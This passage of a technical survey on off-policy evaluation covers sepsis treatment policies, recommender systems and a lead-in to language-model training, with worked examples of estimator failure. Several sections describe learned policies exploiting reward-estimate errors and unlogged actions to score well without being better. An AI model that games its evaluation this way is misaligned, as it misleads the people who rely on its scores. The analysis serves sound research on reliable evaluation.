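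Limiting the available actions caused a different error. When the program could decide only whether to put patients on a breathing tube, it chose the tube noticeably more often than doctors did. It had learned which patients needed more care, and the tube was the only treatment it could choose. The excess disappeared once fluids and vasopressors were also available.

### Twenty-five patients out of 3,855

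Gottesman and colleagues then tried to measure how good their learned policy was. They split the data at random 50 times, each time learning a policy from 80% of the patients and evaluating it on the other 20%. Each policy recommended a single action in each state, so a patient's treatment counted in the evaluation only if every recorded action matched the recommendation.

On average, 25 of the 3,855 test patients met this condition. Gottesman and colleagues call this number the effective sample size. Under the definition used earlier, it is only an upper limit on the effective sample size, because the 25 patients can have unequal weights. These patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour periods instead of 13. Short stays are much easier to match. If doctors chose the recommended action half the time, they would match it throughout a four-period stay in 6% of cases,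 and throughout a 13-period stay in about one case in 8,000.

The policy's differences from the doctors explain only part of this, since even a policy that always took the doctors' most common action in each state matched just 167 patients.

Different estimators gave very different answers:

| Estimator | Result |
|---|---|
| Importance sampling without rescaled weights | Values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to 100 |
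| The learned model of patients | About 70 for the learned policy |
| Weighted doubly robust, which corrects a model's predictions with weighted records | The learned policy seemed better than the doctors, but the uncertainty was large |
| Weighted importance sampling, decision by decision | Never treating anyone scored best |

The figure of 70 is not credible. With a discount factor of 0.95 and 13 periods, the 21% mortality under the doctors' treatment corresponds to a value of about 30, and zero mortality to about 51. To reach 70, the policy would have to save every patient and cut the average stay roughly in half. The model had little data on many of the actions the policy chose, so it repeated the overestimates that had led the policy to choose them.

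### Why never treating anyone can score best

The success of the never-treat policy shows how an estimator can fail. In an invented example that separates the two possible causes, 80 of 100 patients are mildly ill and 20 are severely ill. Doctors treat half of the mild cases and all of the severe ones. Of the 40 untreated patients, 38 survive.

If the file records severity, the doctors' probability of not treating a mild case is 0.5, so each untreated patient has a weight of 2. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights, 80, and estimates 95% survival for never treating. This estimate leaves out the severe cases. If none of them would survive without treatment, the true figure is 76%. A sign of this missing support is that the weights average 0.8 across the 100 patients, when they should average about 1.

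If the file does not record severity, the probability of not treating appears to be 0.4 for everyone. Each untreated patient gets a weight of 2.5, the weights average exactly 1, and the estimate is still 95%. An analyst cannot detect this confounding from the weights and needs to know from outside the file that doctors could see how ill the patients were.

Gottesman and colleagues say they got their result because patients who received neither drug were a lower-risk group. Both faults could have contributed in the real data.

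A graph commonly used to evaluate sepsis treatment policies can make a poor policy look good. Several studies plot mortality against the difference between the dose a policy recommends and the dose the patient received. The graph is often U-shaped, with the fewest deaths where the two doses agree. However, a policy of random doses and a policy of no treatment also produced U-shapes, and for vasopressors their graphs were practically indistinguishable from the learned policy's. The U-shape arises mostly because sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often.

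### The dispute over the AI Clinician

Jeter and colleagues pointed to the same symptom in the AI Clinician's published results. In most of the 500 runs, a policy of never giving any drugs scored higher than the doctors' policy. They argued that importance weighting leaves out difficult patients for whom the AI Clinician and the doctors chose differently, while the doctors' score includes every death.

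Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) agree in their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, that the estimate for never treating counts only the healthiest patients. They deny that this explains the AI Clinician's score, because their policy gives more vasopressors than doctors do and so cannot be a no-treatment policy in disguise. This is a fair answer to that narrow criticism, but the same estimator ranks the absurd policy of never treating above the doctors, so it cannot establish that the AI Clinician is better than them by ranking it higher. They do not report how many patients carried weight in the AI Clinician's own estimate, which would be the most helpful figure.

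Jeter and colleagues also rebuilt the system, using data from 5,366 patients who had all received both fluids and vasopressors, and dividing treatment into one-hour periods instead of four-hour ones. Their best policy again had a much higher estimated value than the doctors' treatment. But for one patient, it recommended no treatment during hours in which blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum. Komorowski and colleagues object that this was a different model trained on a different group, and that one patient is little evidence. They add that this patient's own doctors had tolerated very low pressure for more than ten hours with little increase in drugs, which suggests that something important was missing from the record. The rebuilt system shows that a policy can have a high estimated value and still give alarming advice, though not that the AI Clinician gave such advice.

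The reply's main evidence of safety concerns support. The team had removed rare actions from the program's options, and in 513 of the 750 states the recommended action made up more than 5% of the doctors' decisions. This is a support constraint of the kind that should prevent the choice of treatment C, and it answers the worst fear about untried treatments. It has three limits:

- In the other 237 states, or 32%, the recommended action made up 5% of decisions or less.
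- With about 330 decisions in an average state, 5% is about 17 records. At a survival rate of 80%, the standard error would be about 10 points.
- The rule applies to one decision at a time. If doctors took the recommended action 30% of the time, they would follow the advice for 13 periods in a row about once in 6 million cases.

Frequent use doesn't remove confounding either, as the example of treatments A and B showed.

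Komorowski and colleagues also defend their model of patients with a simulation of 2.5 million courses of treatment under the doctors' policy, which gave a mortality of 22.47%, against 22.5% in the data. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model built by counting transitions will almost automatically reproduce the overall death rate of the data it came from. The simulation also followed the doctors' choices, so it did not test the model's predictions for cases where the program's choices differed from theirs.

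The two teams also disagree about the reward. Jeter and colleagues say that a program that learns only from long-term survival cannot learn the link between treatment and blood pressure, so they wanted short-term rewards for keeping blood pressure at a safe level. Komorowski and colleagues answer that improving short-term measurements has sometimes led to worse survival in trials, and that survival is what matters to patients. Komorowski and colleagues have the stronger argument about the goal, but a reward that arrives only at the end makes it much harder to work out which decisions helped.

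Both teams reject clinical use of the AI Clinician as it stood. Komorowski and colleagues write that it may have learned some incorrect decisions and needs testing on new patients. Given the dispute, the AI Clinician is a demonstration of a method, with no reliable estimate of its effect.

### Random doses that outscore doctors

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, based a systematic test on the never-treat anomaly. They compared ten policies on MIMIC-III sepsis patients, using nine measures, 13 patient groups, three rewards and five random seeds, for a total of 17,550 evaluations. Half of the policies were *naive baselines*, which ignore the patient's condition. If such a policy outscores the doctors, the evaluation is most likely faulty.

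The survival reward was +100 or −100 at the end of the stay. The organ-failure reward added points for changes in organ function and in lactate, a chemical sign of poor circulation. The early-warning reward subtracted a risk score in every period, plus one point for death. The table gives the estimates from weighted importance sampling, and its top row gives the average that the doctors' patients actually obtained.

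| Policy | Early-warning reward | Survival reward | Organ-failure reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | −4.39 | 61.5 | 9.5 |
| Random doses | −3.84 | 86.8 | 16.3 |
| Doses drawn at their usual frequencies, whoever the patient | −3.78 | 86.9 | 16.4 |
| No treatment | −4.58 | 84.3 | 13.3 |
| Highest dose of both, always | −4.62 | −89.1 | −12.3 |

Random doses scored higher than the doctors' doses under all three rewards. A deep Q-network, which is ordinary Q-learning with a neural network and no protection against overestimates, scored −3.79 under the early-warning reward. This was no better than random dosing, although the score alone would look like a success. The network's choices also rarely matched the doctors', with an agreement score of 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1.

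The scores under the survival reward suggest that a single survivor, or a few with equally long records, carried nearly all the weight in each estimate. Never treating and two of the learned policies all scored exactly 84.29. With the study's discount factor of 0.99, that is the return of one survivor with a record of 18 periods (100 × 0.99¹⁷). The policy that used the doctors' usual frequencies scored 86.87, which is the return of a survivor with 15 periods (100 × 0.99¹⁴).

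The doubly robust estimator did no better. Under the survival reward, its estimates for every policy fell between −0.95 and −0.35, although the doctors' actual average was 61.5. It also ranked a policy of giving the highest possible doses above one trained to imitate the doctors.

Luo and colleagues attribute part of the problem to errors in estimating the doctors' policy. Importance weights divide by the estimated probability of what the doctors did, so the smallest probabilities have the largest effect, and their model was least accurate on those. Calibration, a standard correction that adjusts a model's confidence to match its accuracy, made the largest weights larger.

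Naive baselines can reveal a broken estimator and take little work to add. Developers of language models could run the same check by scoring a policy that ignores the prompt. A policy that beats the baselines may still be bad, because beating them doesn't show that the estimator works.

### How the conservative methods fared

Luo and colleagues also trained CQL, IQL and BCQ, three methods that were useful in simulators because they avoid or penalise actions that don't appear in the logged data. The next table shows each method's estimated value and its agreement with the doctors.

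| Policy | Value, early-warning reward | Agreement | Value, survival reward | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-network | −3.79 | 0.06 | 87.6 | 0.20 |
| CQL | −4.10 | 0.33 | 89.4 | 0.24 |
| IQL | −5.83 | 0.34 | 84.3 | 0.32 |
| BCQ | −4.58 | 0.23 | 84.3 | 0.24 |
| Imitation of doctors | −4.22 | 0.31 | 86.7 | 0.31 |
| No treatment | −4.58 | 0.20 | 84.3 | 0.20 |

Under the early-warning reward, CQL and IQL agreed with the doctors about as often as the imitation policy did, and far more often than the Q-network, so in that sense the protection worked. Under the survival reward, IQL's agreement hardly changed, but CQL's fell to 0.24. A conservative method therefore does not guarantee choices similar to the doctors' under every reward.

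The value estimates give no consistent ranking. CQL had the highest estimate under the survival reward, while IQL had the lowest of any policy under the early-warning reward. BCQ tied with never treating under all three rewards, and the two had almost the same dosing errors, so BCQ may have recommended little treatment to most patients. Since random doses also scored well, these figures cannot show whether pessimism helps patients.

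CQL looked better than imitation in one group, patients who recovered quickly but had unstable risk scores. Its estimate was −1.90, against −3.01 for imitation and −3.41 for the doctors. Luo and colleagues see this as a sign that reinforcement learning could help particular patients. But with so many groups and measures, some favourable results would appear by chance, and this one comes from the same unreliable estimator. The reinforcement-learning policies also used only a single linear layer, unlike the imitation policy, so larger networks might have behaved differently.

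### Do the weights make patients comparable?

The failures described so far show up in final scores, but analysts can also test the weights before examining the outcomes. They do this by checking *covariate balance*, a common practice in medical statistics. If the weights are right, groups of patients who received different treatments should be similar in age, blood pressure and other recorded features after weighting.

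Spear, Pope and Sebire (2026), in *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*, applied the covariate balance check to the usual sepsis data, with up to 18 decisions per patient. The differences between groups exceeded the usual limit of 0.25. This is weak evidence of imbalance, because they divided each difference by its standard error instead of by the spread among patients, and on that scale even perfectly balanced groups would differ by about 0.8 on average. They acknowledge that the usual limit may not strictly apply.

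Spear and colleagues' comparison with unweighted data is more informative. Weighting should make the groups more alike, but on test patients it improved the balance of the typical feature only for the first two decisions. With 25 possible actions at each decision, there are 390,625 possible sequences of four decisions, so very few patients share one. When they reduced the choice to five levels of fluid, weighting improved balance for the first four decisions.

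Analysts often control extreme weights by capping them or rescaling them to add up to one. Both techniques made the groups seem better balanced throughout the stay, but Spear and colleagues show that this improvement was illusory. Over long sequences, every patient's weight reaches the cap, so all patients have equal weights again and the method reproduces the unweighted comparison.

A failed balance check can mean that the model of the doctors' choices is wrong, that a confounding factor is missing, or that there are too few patients to tell. Passing the check would not rule out confounding, because researchers can't compare groups on a factor that the records don't contain.

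### A language model proposes and a critic chooses

*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that works much like BCQ, except that a language model proposes the candidate actions. The language model has 4 billion parameters and was fine-tuned to imitate doctors' choices among the 25 dose combinations. At each decision it proposes eight candidates, possibly with duplicates. A separate value network (the critic), trained on outcomes with IQL, then picks the candidate with the highest estimated value, favoring those on which its two value estimates roughly agree.

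The critic can choose only what the language model proposes. Let F(a) be the total probability, under the language model, of all actions that the critic ranks no higher than a, and F⁻(a) the same total without a itself. With N candidates, the policy chooses a with probability

$$\pi(a)=F(a)^N-F^-(a)^N$$

F is 1 for the action the critic scores highest. With eight candidates, the system chooses that action 57% of the time if the language model proposes it 10% of the time, and about 8% of the time if the model proposes it 1% of the time. The formula also gives the exact probabilities required for importance weighting, which free-text advice would not.

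On a scale from −1 to 1, the doubly robust estimate of the system's value for 500 held-out patients was 0.881, compared with 0.667 for a model of the doctors' decisions. The estimated gain was 0.214, with a 95% interval from 0.091 to 0.300. A method that predicts values directly, without importance weights, gave a smaller gain of about 0.12.

Pei and colleagues report diagnostics that give strong reasons for doubt. The effective sample size was 1.9 out of 500 patients. One patient accounted for about two thirds of the total weight, and 47% of the probability ratios for single decisions were so extreme that the analysis capped them. The interval comes from resampling the same 500 patients with all the models held fixed, so it cannot reflect how unrepresentative the one or two dominant patients might be. The two estimation methods share the same value predictions, so their agreement is not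 independent confirmation.

Other results in the study are implausible. The language model that only imitated doctors scored −0.108, far below the doctors it imitated, with an interval from −0.367 to 1.411. Without the preference for agreement between the critic's estimates, the full system scored 1.022, which is higher than the maximum possible value. The headline value of 0.881 is also hard to believe, because if stays kept their average length, it would correspond to a mortality of about 2%, whereas 15% of these patients died. Pei and colleagues warn against reading their values as changes in mortality.

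The comparisons between versions of the system are more useful. The system worked about as well when the critic chose among proposals from a small numerical network that imitated doctors as when it chose among the language model's, so the estimated gain did not come from the language model. When the critic could choose any of the 25 actions, 92% of the ratios needed capping, compared with about half when it was limited to proposals. Taking proposals from an imitation model kept the policy closer to the records, but not close enough for a reliable evaluation.

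For the 571 patients at a second hospital, in Beijing, Pei and colleagues took more care over support by mixing each policy with the doctors' own until no single patient dominated the weights in validation data. The estimated gain was then 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172, which includes zero. Mixing also shrinks any true gain, because it makes a policy more like the doctors' own. This trade-off is basic to retrospective evaluation, because the policies that can be evaluated well from records are those that change treatment the least.

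### Evidence from new patients

These studies can show that a policy's advice is strange, that few records support it, or that an estimator is unreliable, but not whether the policy would harm or benefit patients, because nobody has treated patients according to it. This limits the policy's critics as much as its developers. For example, advice to withhold drugs from the sickest patients looks dangerous on medical grounds, but the records contain no group of patients who were treated on that advice and died as a result.

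Zhao (2026) reviews the field in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* and finds many learned policies but little evidence from using them in care. Zhao notes that methods such as CQL and IQL reduce extrapolation but cannot correct for confounding, and recommends moving in steps from retrospective estimates to tests on new patients, with the system having more influence on patients at each step.

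One early step is silent deployment, also called shadow mode, in which the system runs on current patients but the staff treating them do not see its advice. This can reveal late or missing data, and other doctors can review the recommendations for obvious dangers. It adds no evidence about survival under the new policy, because treatment stays the same.

Doctors who see the program's advice may accept, change or ignore it, so the policy that determines patients' treatment combines the program's recommendations with the doctors' decisions. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) examines how intensive-care clinicians respond to recommendations from a system that builds on the AI Clinician. It notes that earlier AI systems for sepsis have generally not changed treatment decisions or outcomes once hospitals introduced them. It also cites an estimate that treatment models could cut mortality from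 around 13% to around 5%, but the retrospective evaluations described here are far too uncertain to support a reduction that large.

A randomised trial could directly measure the effect of a policy's advice. Randomly assigning which doctors or patients have access to the advice should balance unrecorded differences in severity between the groups, which addresses confounding. The trial would also provide data on treatments that doctors had rarely chosen before. Patients would bear the risk of those treatments, so retrospective checks still matter for deciding which policies are safe enough to try.

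## Recommender systems: logged data compared with live tests

Online shops, video sites and advertising networks routinely run randomised trials called *A/B tests*. A random group of users gets a new system while the rest keep the old one, and the company compares clicks, sales or viewing time. *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* (Sakhi, Gilotte and Rohde, 2026) describes this as the gold standard for measuring whether a change is an improvement. Companies can therefore directly test a recommendation policy learned from logged data, which was never done with the sepsis policies.

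The logs also have an advantage over hospital records, because the company can store the probability of each choice. Hospital researchers have to estimate how likely a doctor was to choose each treatment. In a recommender system, a program makes the choice, often partly at random so that it can explore and vary what people see. The program's choice depends only on the information it receives, so hidden reasons for the choice cannot confound the results if the log keeps all of that information.

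In a recommender system, the situation is a user visiting a page, the action is an item or ranked list of items, and the reward is usually a click or purchase. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) note in *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Recommender Systems* that researchers often treat each recommendation as a one-step problem, which is inaccurate if the recommendation affects later visits. Most language-model training has the same one-step form.

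Companies still rely on offline estimates because live tests are slow. *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems* (Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2018) reports that a live test usually lasts several weeks, and that engineers must first bring the prototype up to production standard. Companies often use the offline estimate to choose which systems to test live.

### An item that nobody saw can score best

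Suppose a site has three items, A, B and C, and rewards between −1 and 0. The old system showed A and B each half the time and never showed C. The last two columns give the importance-weighted estimate for a policy that always shows the item.

| Item | Share of the log | Average reward | Estimate | Estimate after adding 1 to every reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| B | 50% | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0.4 |
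| C | 0% | unknown | 0 | 0 |

On the original scale, C wins. Adding 1 to every reward changes nothing about the users or their preferences, yet A now wins.

The estimate is a sum over logged records, and a policy that always shows C gives every record a weight of zero, so the sum is zero whatever C is worth. In *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020) prove that, in general, the estimate omits exactly the reward the new policy would earn from unsupported actions, and so treats those actions as if they earned zero.

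The effect depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. The estimator is as pessimistic as possible about missing items when zero is the lowest possible reward, as with clicks, and as optimistic as possible when zero is the highest. With the sepsis reward of +100 for survival and −100 for death, it would score an untried drug as if it saved half the patients.

More data does not correct the error caused by unsupported actions. Sachdeva and colleagues give an example with rewards between −1 and 0, where a good policy is worth −0.1 and a bad one −0.7. Suppose the bad policy chooses unsupported actions 60% of the time and each of them earns −1. Those actions contribute −0.6 to its true value, but the estimate omits them and comes out at −0.1, the same as for the good policy, even with an infinite log.

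### Overfitting to the weights

The same problem appears when the old system could have shown every item but the log is too small to include them all. Swaminathan and Joachims call this *propensity overfitting* in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning* (2015). A propensity is the probability that the old system would choose a given action.

In a version of their example, a shop has 1,000 products and 1,000 kinds of visitor, with one ideal product for each kind of visitor. Recommending the ideal product earns a reward of 2, and recommending any other earns 1. The old system recommended products at random, and the log has at most one visitor of each kind. If a new policy repeats every logged choice, each record gets a weight of 1,000, so the policy's estimated value is at least 1,000, although no policy can earn more than 2.

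Subtracting 2 from every reward makes the ideal product earn 0 and the others −1. A policy that avoids every logged choice then gives all the records zero weight and scores 0, the same as the perfect policy. Whether the learner copies the logged choices or avoids them therefore depends on the reward scale.

Both errors show up in the average importance weight, which should be close to 1 but is 1,000 for the copying policy and 0 for the avoiding one. Swaminathan and Joachims therefore use weighted importance sampling, as in the sepsis studies. This method, also called *self-normalisation*, divides the weighted sum of rewards by the sum of the weights. The estimate then stays within the range of observed rewards, and adding a constant to every reward adds the same constant to every estimate.

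The experiments tested the idea on logs made from four labelled datasets. A weak model chose sets of labels, and the learner saw only how many labels were wrong in each set. The table gives the results for two datasets, averaged over ten runs.

| Method and reward scale | Average weight, TMC | Wrong labels out of 22, TMC | Average weight, LYRL | Wrong labels out of 4, LYRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
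| Ordinary weighting, negative rewards | 0.00 | 17.3 | 0.18 | 2.4 |
| Ordinary weighting, positive rewards | 2.80 | 2.2 | 1.23 | 0.9 |
| Self-normalised, negative rewards | 0.94 | 2.1 | 0.95 | 0.8 |
| Self-normalised, positive rewards | 0.94 | 2.1 | 0.95 | 0.8 |

With negative rewards, ordinary weighting on TMC produced a policy that avoided the logged choices almost completely and did worse than random guessing. The weak model that generated the log got only 3.4 labels wrong. The learner clearly exploited actions that could not be evaluated from the logged data, although the experiment used labelled data instead of real users.

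The ordinary method already penalized estimates that vary a lot between records, which is a form of pessimism. The penalty could not prevent the failure, because a policy that gives every record zero weight has an estimate with no measured variance. An uncertainty measure that uses only the weighted records can therefore be zero where there is no evidence.

*Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation* (2026) describes self-normalisation as a standard tool among practitioners and argues for a different correction. An additive correction chooses a baseline β and estimates

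$$\hat V_\beta(\pi)=\beta+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}{\mu(a_i\mid s_i)}\,(r_i-\beta)$$

If the old system could have chosen every action, any fixed β gives the right answer on average, and a good choice of β reduces the noise. If the old system could never have chosen some actions, the formula values each of them at β. Self-normalisation instead values them at the average reward of the policy's other actions, so a policy that shows A 10% of the time and C 90% gets −0.4, the same as always showing A. With either correction, the estimate no longer depends on where the reward scale puts zero, but neither provides evidence about C.

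### Three remedies for missing actions

Sachdeva and colleagues compare three ways of handling actions that the old system could not have chosen.

*Restricting the actions* sets the probability of every unsupported action to zero and rescales the rest. The estimates are then unbiased, but the new system can never show a user an item that the old system could not have shown that user, even if the log has many records of similar items and users. The new system must also compute the old system's probabilities for every visit, and after several rounds of retraining, it must do this for a series of old systems.

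*Extrapolating the rewards* means assigning assumed rewards to the actions missing from the log. The cautious version assigns the lowest possible reward. Another version uses predictions from a model trained on the logged rewards, as the doubly robust estimator does automatically. The resulting bias equals the model's average error on the missing actions, weighted by how often the new policy would choose them. The log has no rewards for those actions, so that error can't be checked directly.

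*Restricting the policies* lets the new policy use unsupported actions up to a limit κ. Enforcing the limit might seem to require a list of every missing action, but the average weight is enough. If D(π) is the share of a policy's choices that are unsupported, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}{\mu(a_i\mid s_i)}\right]=1-D(\pi)$$

An average importance weight of 0.9 in a large log means that about 10% of the policy's choices are actions the logging system would never take. The calculation needs only the stored probability of each logged action.

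In the example with A, B and C, the learner chooses A if its actions are restricted or if it assumes the worst reward. With a limit of 10%, it would still show C 10% of the time, because showing A the other 90% gives an estimated value of −0.36, compared with −0.4 for always showing A. If C is really worth −1, the true value of this mix is −0.46. The mistake then lowers the true value by 0.06, whereas always showing C would lower it by 0.6. In practice, Sachdeva and colleagues enforce the limit by adding a constant to every reward during training. Any constant above 0.4 makes the learner choose A here.

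A developer without a fixed limit needs a way to choose the constant. Their method estimates the reward of actions that the old system rarely chose and uses that estimate for actions the system never chose. This is reasonable if the old system avoided bad items, since the items it rarely chose should then resemble those it never chose.

They tested the remedies on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, and on credit-card data with eight possible actions. They removed every action to which the old policy gave less than a 1% probability, and made that policy less and less random so that more actions fell below the threshold. Ordinary weighting performed worse as support shrank, and it performed badly when they shifted the rewards from [0, 1] to [−1, 0]. Restricting the actions also did poorly, probably because it often removed the best one. Restricting the policies and the doubly robust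 estimator both did well on both datasets. But the doubly robust estimator became much less accurate when its reward model was given only some of the input features, a problem that restricting the policies avoids because it doesn't use a reward model.

The next table shows the accuracy of the policy restriction on the photographs, with three ways of choosing the constant.

| Unsupported actions | Choice made with the true answers | Choice based on rare actions | Choice assuming the worst reward |
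|---|---|---|---|
| 43% | 88.4% | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| 69% | 86.5% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| 81% | 85.2% | 84.7% | 83.5% |

With 81% of actions missing, the log covered only about two of the ten classes for a typical photograph. The learned policy still did well because a class missing for one photograph was present for similar ones. This result is encouraging for language models, which also depend on similarity between cases, but photographs of ten kinds of object are a much easier test of similarity than open-ended answers.

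These experiments isolate the effect of missing support better than the medical studies could, because the removed actions had exactly zero probability and the test data contained the correct answer for every photograph. The failure after the shift in rewards is therefore direct evidence that missing actions can mislead a learner, though the experiments again involved no live users.

### When the winner's prediction is too high

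Many recommenders do not use importance weights. They train a model to predict clicks and show the item with the highest prediction. This exposes them to the *optimiser's curse*, the same overestimation that arose in the choice of treatment C.

Suppose ten items each have a true click rate of 5%, and each was shown 100 times in the logged data. The highest recorded click rate among them will average about 8.6%. A company that picks the item with the highest recorded rate will expect about 8.6% but get about 5% in live use. The choice does no harm, because the items are equally good. A disappointing live result therefore shows that the prediction was too high, but not that a different choice would have been better.

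Jeunen and Goethals (2022), in *Pessimistic decision-making for recommender systems*, use a form of linear regression that estimates both an item's reward and the uncertainty of that estimate. They then rank items by a lower bound on the reward instead of the estimate itself. Across a wide range of simulated environments, this reduced overestimation and improved the recommendations. The gains were clearest when the old system had chosen with little randomness, the log was small and there were many items. Because the recommendations improved, the overestimates must have been affecting which items the learner chose. This is evidence from simulation that the learner was exploiting errors in its reward estimates, under the conditions where the log's coverage is worst.

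Ranked lists make the problem harder because there are so many of them. A shop that picks ten products out of 1,000 and puts them in order has about 10³⁰ possible lists, nearly all absent from any log. Cief, Kveton and Kompan (2022), in *Pessimistic Off-Policy Optimization for Learning to Rank*, avoid this by building the lower bound for a list from the bounds for its items. In one of their models, a user reads down the list and clicks the first attractive item. If item k attracts a user with probability θ_k, and L_k is a lower bound on θ_k that is not below zero, the chance of a click satisfies

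$$1-\prod_{k=1}^{K}(1-\theta_k)\;\ge\;1-\prod_{k=1}^{K}(1-L_k)$$

If three items were each seen by 1,000 users and clicked by half of them, the Hoeffding bonus from the treatment example gives each item a lower bound of about 0.46 and the list of all three a lower bound of about 0.84. If each item was instead seen by only one user, who clicked it, the lower bounds for the items and the list are all zero, even though every item has a click rate of 100%.

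Cief and colleagues report that their method beat importance weighting and plain click estimates on four real ranking datasets. This suggests that overestimates can also lead ranking systems to choose poor lists, but the comparison used stored data, with no live test. The method also relies on a model of how people read a list. No similarly simple rule derives the quality of a language model's answer from the quality of its words.

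### Caution can favour popular items

Ranking items by a lower confidence bound favors those with many records. Suppose a popular video has 100,000 showings and a 5% click rate, while a new one has 200 showings and a 10% click rate. The Hoeffding lower bound is about 4.6% for the popular video and 1.4% for the new one, so the pessimistic system keeps showing the popular one. The next log will therefore add records only for the popular video.

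Some of this concentration comes from an unnecessarily loose bound. Hoeffding's inequality holds for any reward between 0 and 1, so it does not account for rare clicks varying less. An exact bound for click counts gives about 4.9% for the popular video and 6.7% for the new one, which would reverse the choice. Cief and colleagues also offer a tighter method, which uses the spread of click rates across all items to estimate a new item's likely rate.

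Tighter bounds cannot help when an item has almost no records. Showing the new video on 1% of the next 100,000 visits would add 1,000 records, enough to answer the question even with the loose bound. A recommender can run this experiment because a bad suggestion usually does little harm, unlike a bad drug dose.

Gao and colleagues reported in 2023 that conservative offline methods promote popular items and suppress less popular ones, which reduces users' long-term satisfaction. This harm comes from avoiding poorly covered items rather than exploiting them. Their proposed method penalises uncertainty less where the old system had shown a varied selection. One of their datasets was KuaiRec, which records nearly every reaction of about 1,400 users of the Chinese video app Kuaishou to about 3,300 videos. Researchers can therefore look up how a user reacted to almost any recommendation, including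 those a normal log would lack. They still need a simulator to model how quickly someone tires of similar videos, because the dataset contains only single reactions.

### Thirty-nine estimates checked against live tests

Gilotte and colleagues studied the records of 39 A/B tests on a commercial recommender, covering hundreds of billions of recommendations. For each test, they used only the old system's log to estimate how many more clicks the new system would get, then compared the estimate with the live result.

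The actions were ranked lists of products, so the importance weights could be enormous. A common remedy is to cap them. In one test, the team looked for a cap that would keep both the noise and the largest possible bias below 1%, about the size of improvement they wanted to detect. The cap had to be below 100 to limit the noise but above 10²³ to guarantee the limit on bias, so they chose 100 and tried different ways of correcting the bias.

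Capping the weights brings back the zero-point problem. With a cap of 100, a record with a true weight of 1,000 counts for a tenth of what it should, and the missing nine tenths count as zero clicks. Since clicks cannot be negative, the estimate is too low for any system that makes successful choices the old one rarely made.

Rescaling the weights by their average helps, but it can fail when the change affects some users more than others. In an example from the paper, 10% of customers have registered with the shop.

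| | Registered customers | Other customers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of customers | 10% | 90% | |
| Reward under the old system | 10 | 1 | 1.9 |
| Reward under the new system | 12 | 1 | 2.1 |
| Share of weight left after capping | 70% | 100% | 97% |

The capped estimate for the new system is 0.1 × 0.7 × 12 + 0.9 × 1, or 1.74. Dividing by 0.97 raises it to about 1.8, but the new system still looks worse than the old one, although it is better. Rescaling the two groups separately gives the correct value, 2.1. The most detailed version rescales each page view separately.

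| Estimator | Correlation with live result | Precision | Real improvements missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped weights | −0.15 | 0.28 | 64% |
| Rescaled overall | 0.24 | 0.47 | 33% |
| Rescaled within groups | 0.36 | 0.53 | 28% |
| Rescaled for each page view | 0.49 | 0.56 | 16% |

Precision is the share of predicted improvements that the live test confirmed. Even the best estimator's predictions were only moderately reliable, and with 39 tests there is considerable uncertainty, since the 80% interval for its correlation was roughly 0.36 to 0.62.

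Gilotte and colleagues consider missing an improvement worse than predicting a false one, because a false prediction wastes only the time of a live test, while a missed improvement may never be tested live. This trade-off changes if a developer releases a policy based only on the offline estimate, because a false prediction then affects every user.

This study shows a gap between offline and live results, and the simplest estimator erred mainly by undervaluing new systems. The study does not show a learner exploiting unsupported actions, because each test compared two given systems and did not search for the policy with the highest estimate. Such a search would favour policies that the estimator overrated, so the correlations may be too optimistic for policies chosen that way.

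### Using logged probabilities within a live test

Eight years later, Sakhi and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the 2018 study, still conclude that offline estimates cannot generally replace A/B tests. They instead use importance weights to improve the A/B tests.

An ordinary A/B test compares average rewards in the two groups and ignores how similar the systems are. Even if both groups use the same system, chance differences between their users add noise. Sakhi and colleagues describe a family of estimators that avoid much of this noise. One that meets their conditions, for one-step decisions, multiplies each reward by

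$$g(s,a)=\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)-\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)+\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)}$$

and adds the two groups' averages of the result. If both systems were equally likely to show an item, g is zero and the record drops out. If only the new system could have shown it, g is 1, and if only the old one could have, g is −1.

Suppose the click rate is 5% and the two systems show different items on only 10% of visits. The test then needs only about a tenth as many visits to reach the same precision. Missing support causes no bias here, because users in the new group provide data on items that the old system never showed. However, the company still has to try the new policy on some of its users.

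### Deployed systems that learn from logs

In 2019, a Google team described an early use of importance weighting to train a recommender at very large scale. The system chose among millions of YouTube videos and learned from feedback on the choices of earlier systems. The team used importance weights to correct for those choices and reported improvements in live experiments. This is good evidence that the correction helped real users, but it does not isolate the effect of unsupported actions, because an uncorrected learner could also have done worse by favouring videos that earlier systems had shown often.

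Kuaishou's OneRec (2025) is trained more like a language model. It generates a list of videos item by item, much as a language model generates text. A user sees only one list at a time, so the log contains no pairs of preferred and rejected lists for the same visit. Kuaishou trained a reward model on users' behaviour, used it to score several lists generated for the same user, and trained the recommender with DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring lists.

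The company reported that people watched for longer in a live test. The reward model had to score lists that nobody had seen, so it could have overrated some of them, but the average gain does not show how often it did. The live test measures whether the new lists increase watch time, so it can detect overestimates large enough to cancel the gain. It would also count longer watch time as a success even if people were no more satisfied.

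## Language-model experiments: how offline training fails

A recommender company can find out within weeks whether a new system gets more clicks, but having people read and judge a new language model's answers is slow and expensive. Most experiments on offline training of language models therefore use another model as the judge. One early study, which took its methods directly from offline reinforcement learning, tested its chatbots on people instead.

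### Dialogue models trained on logged chats

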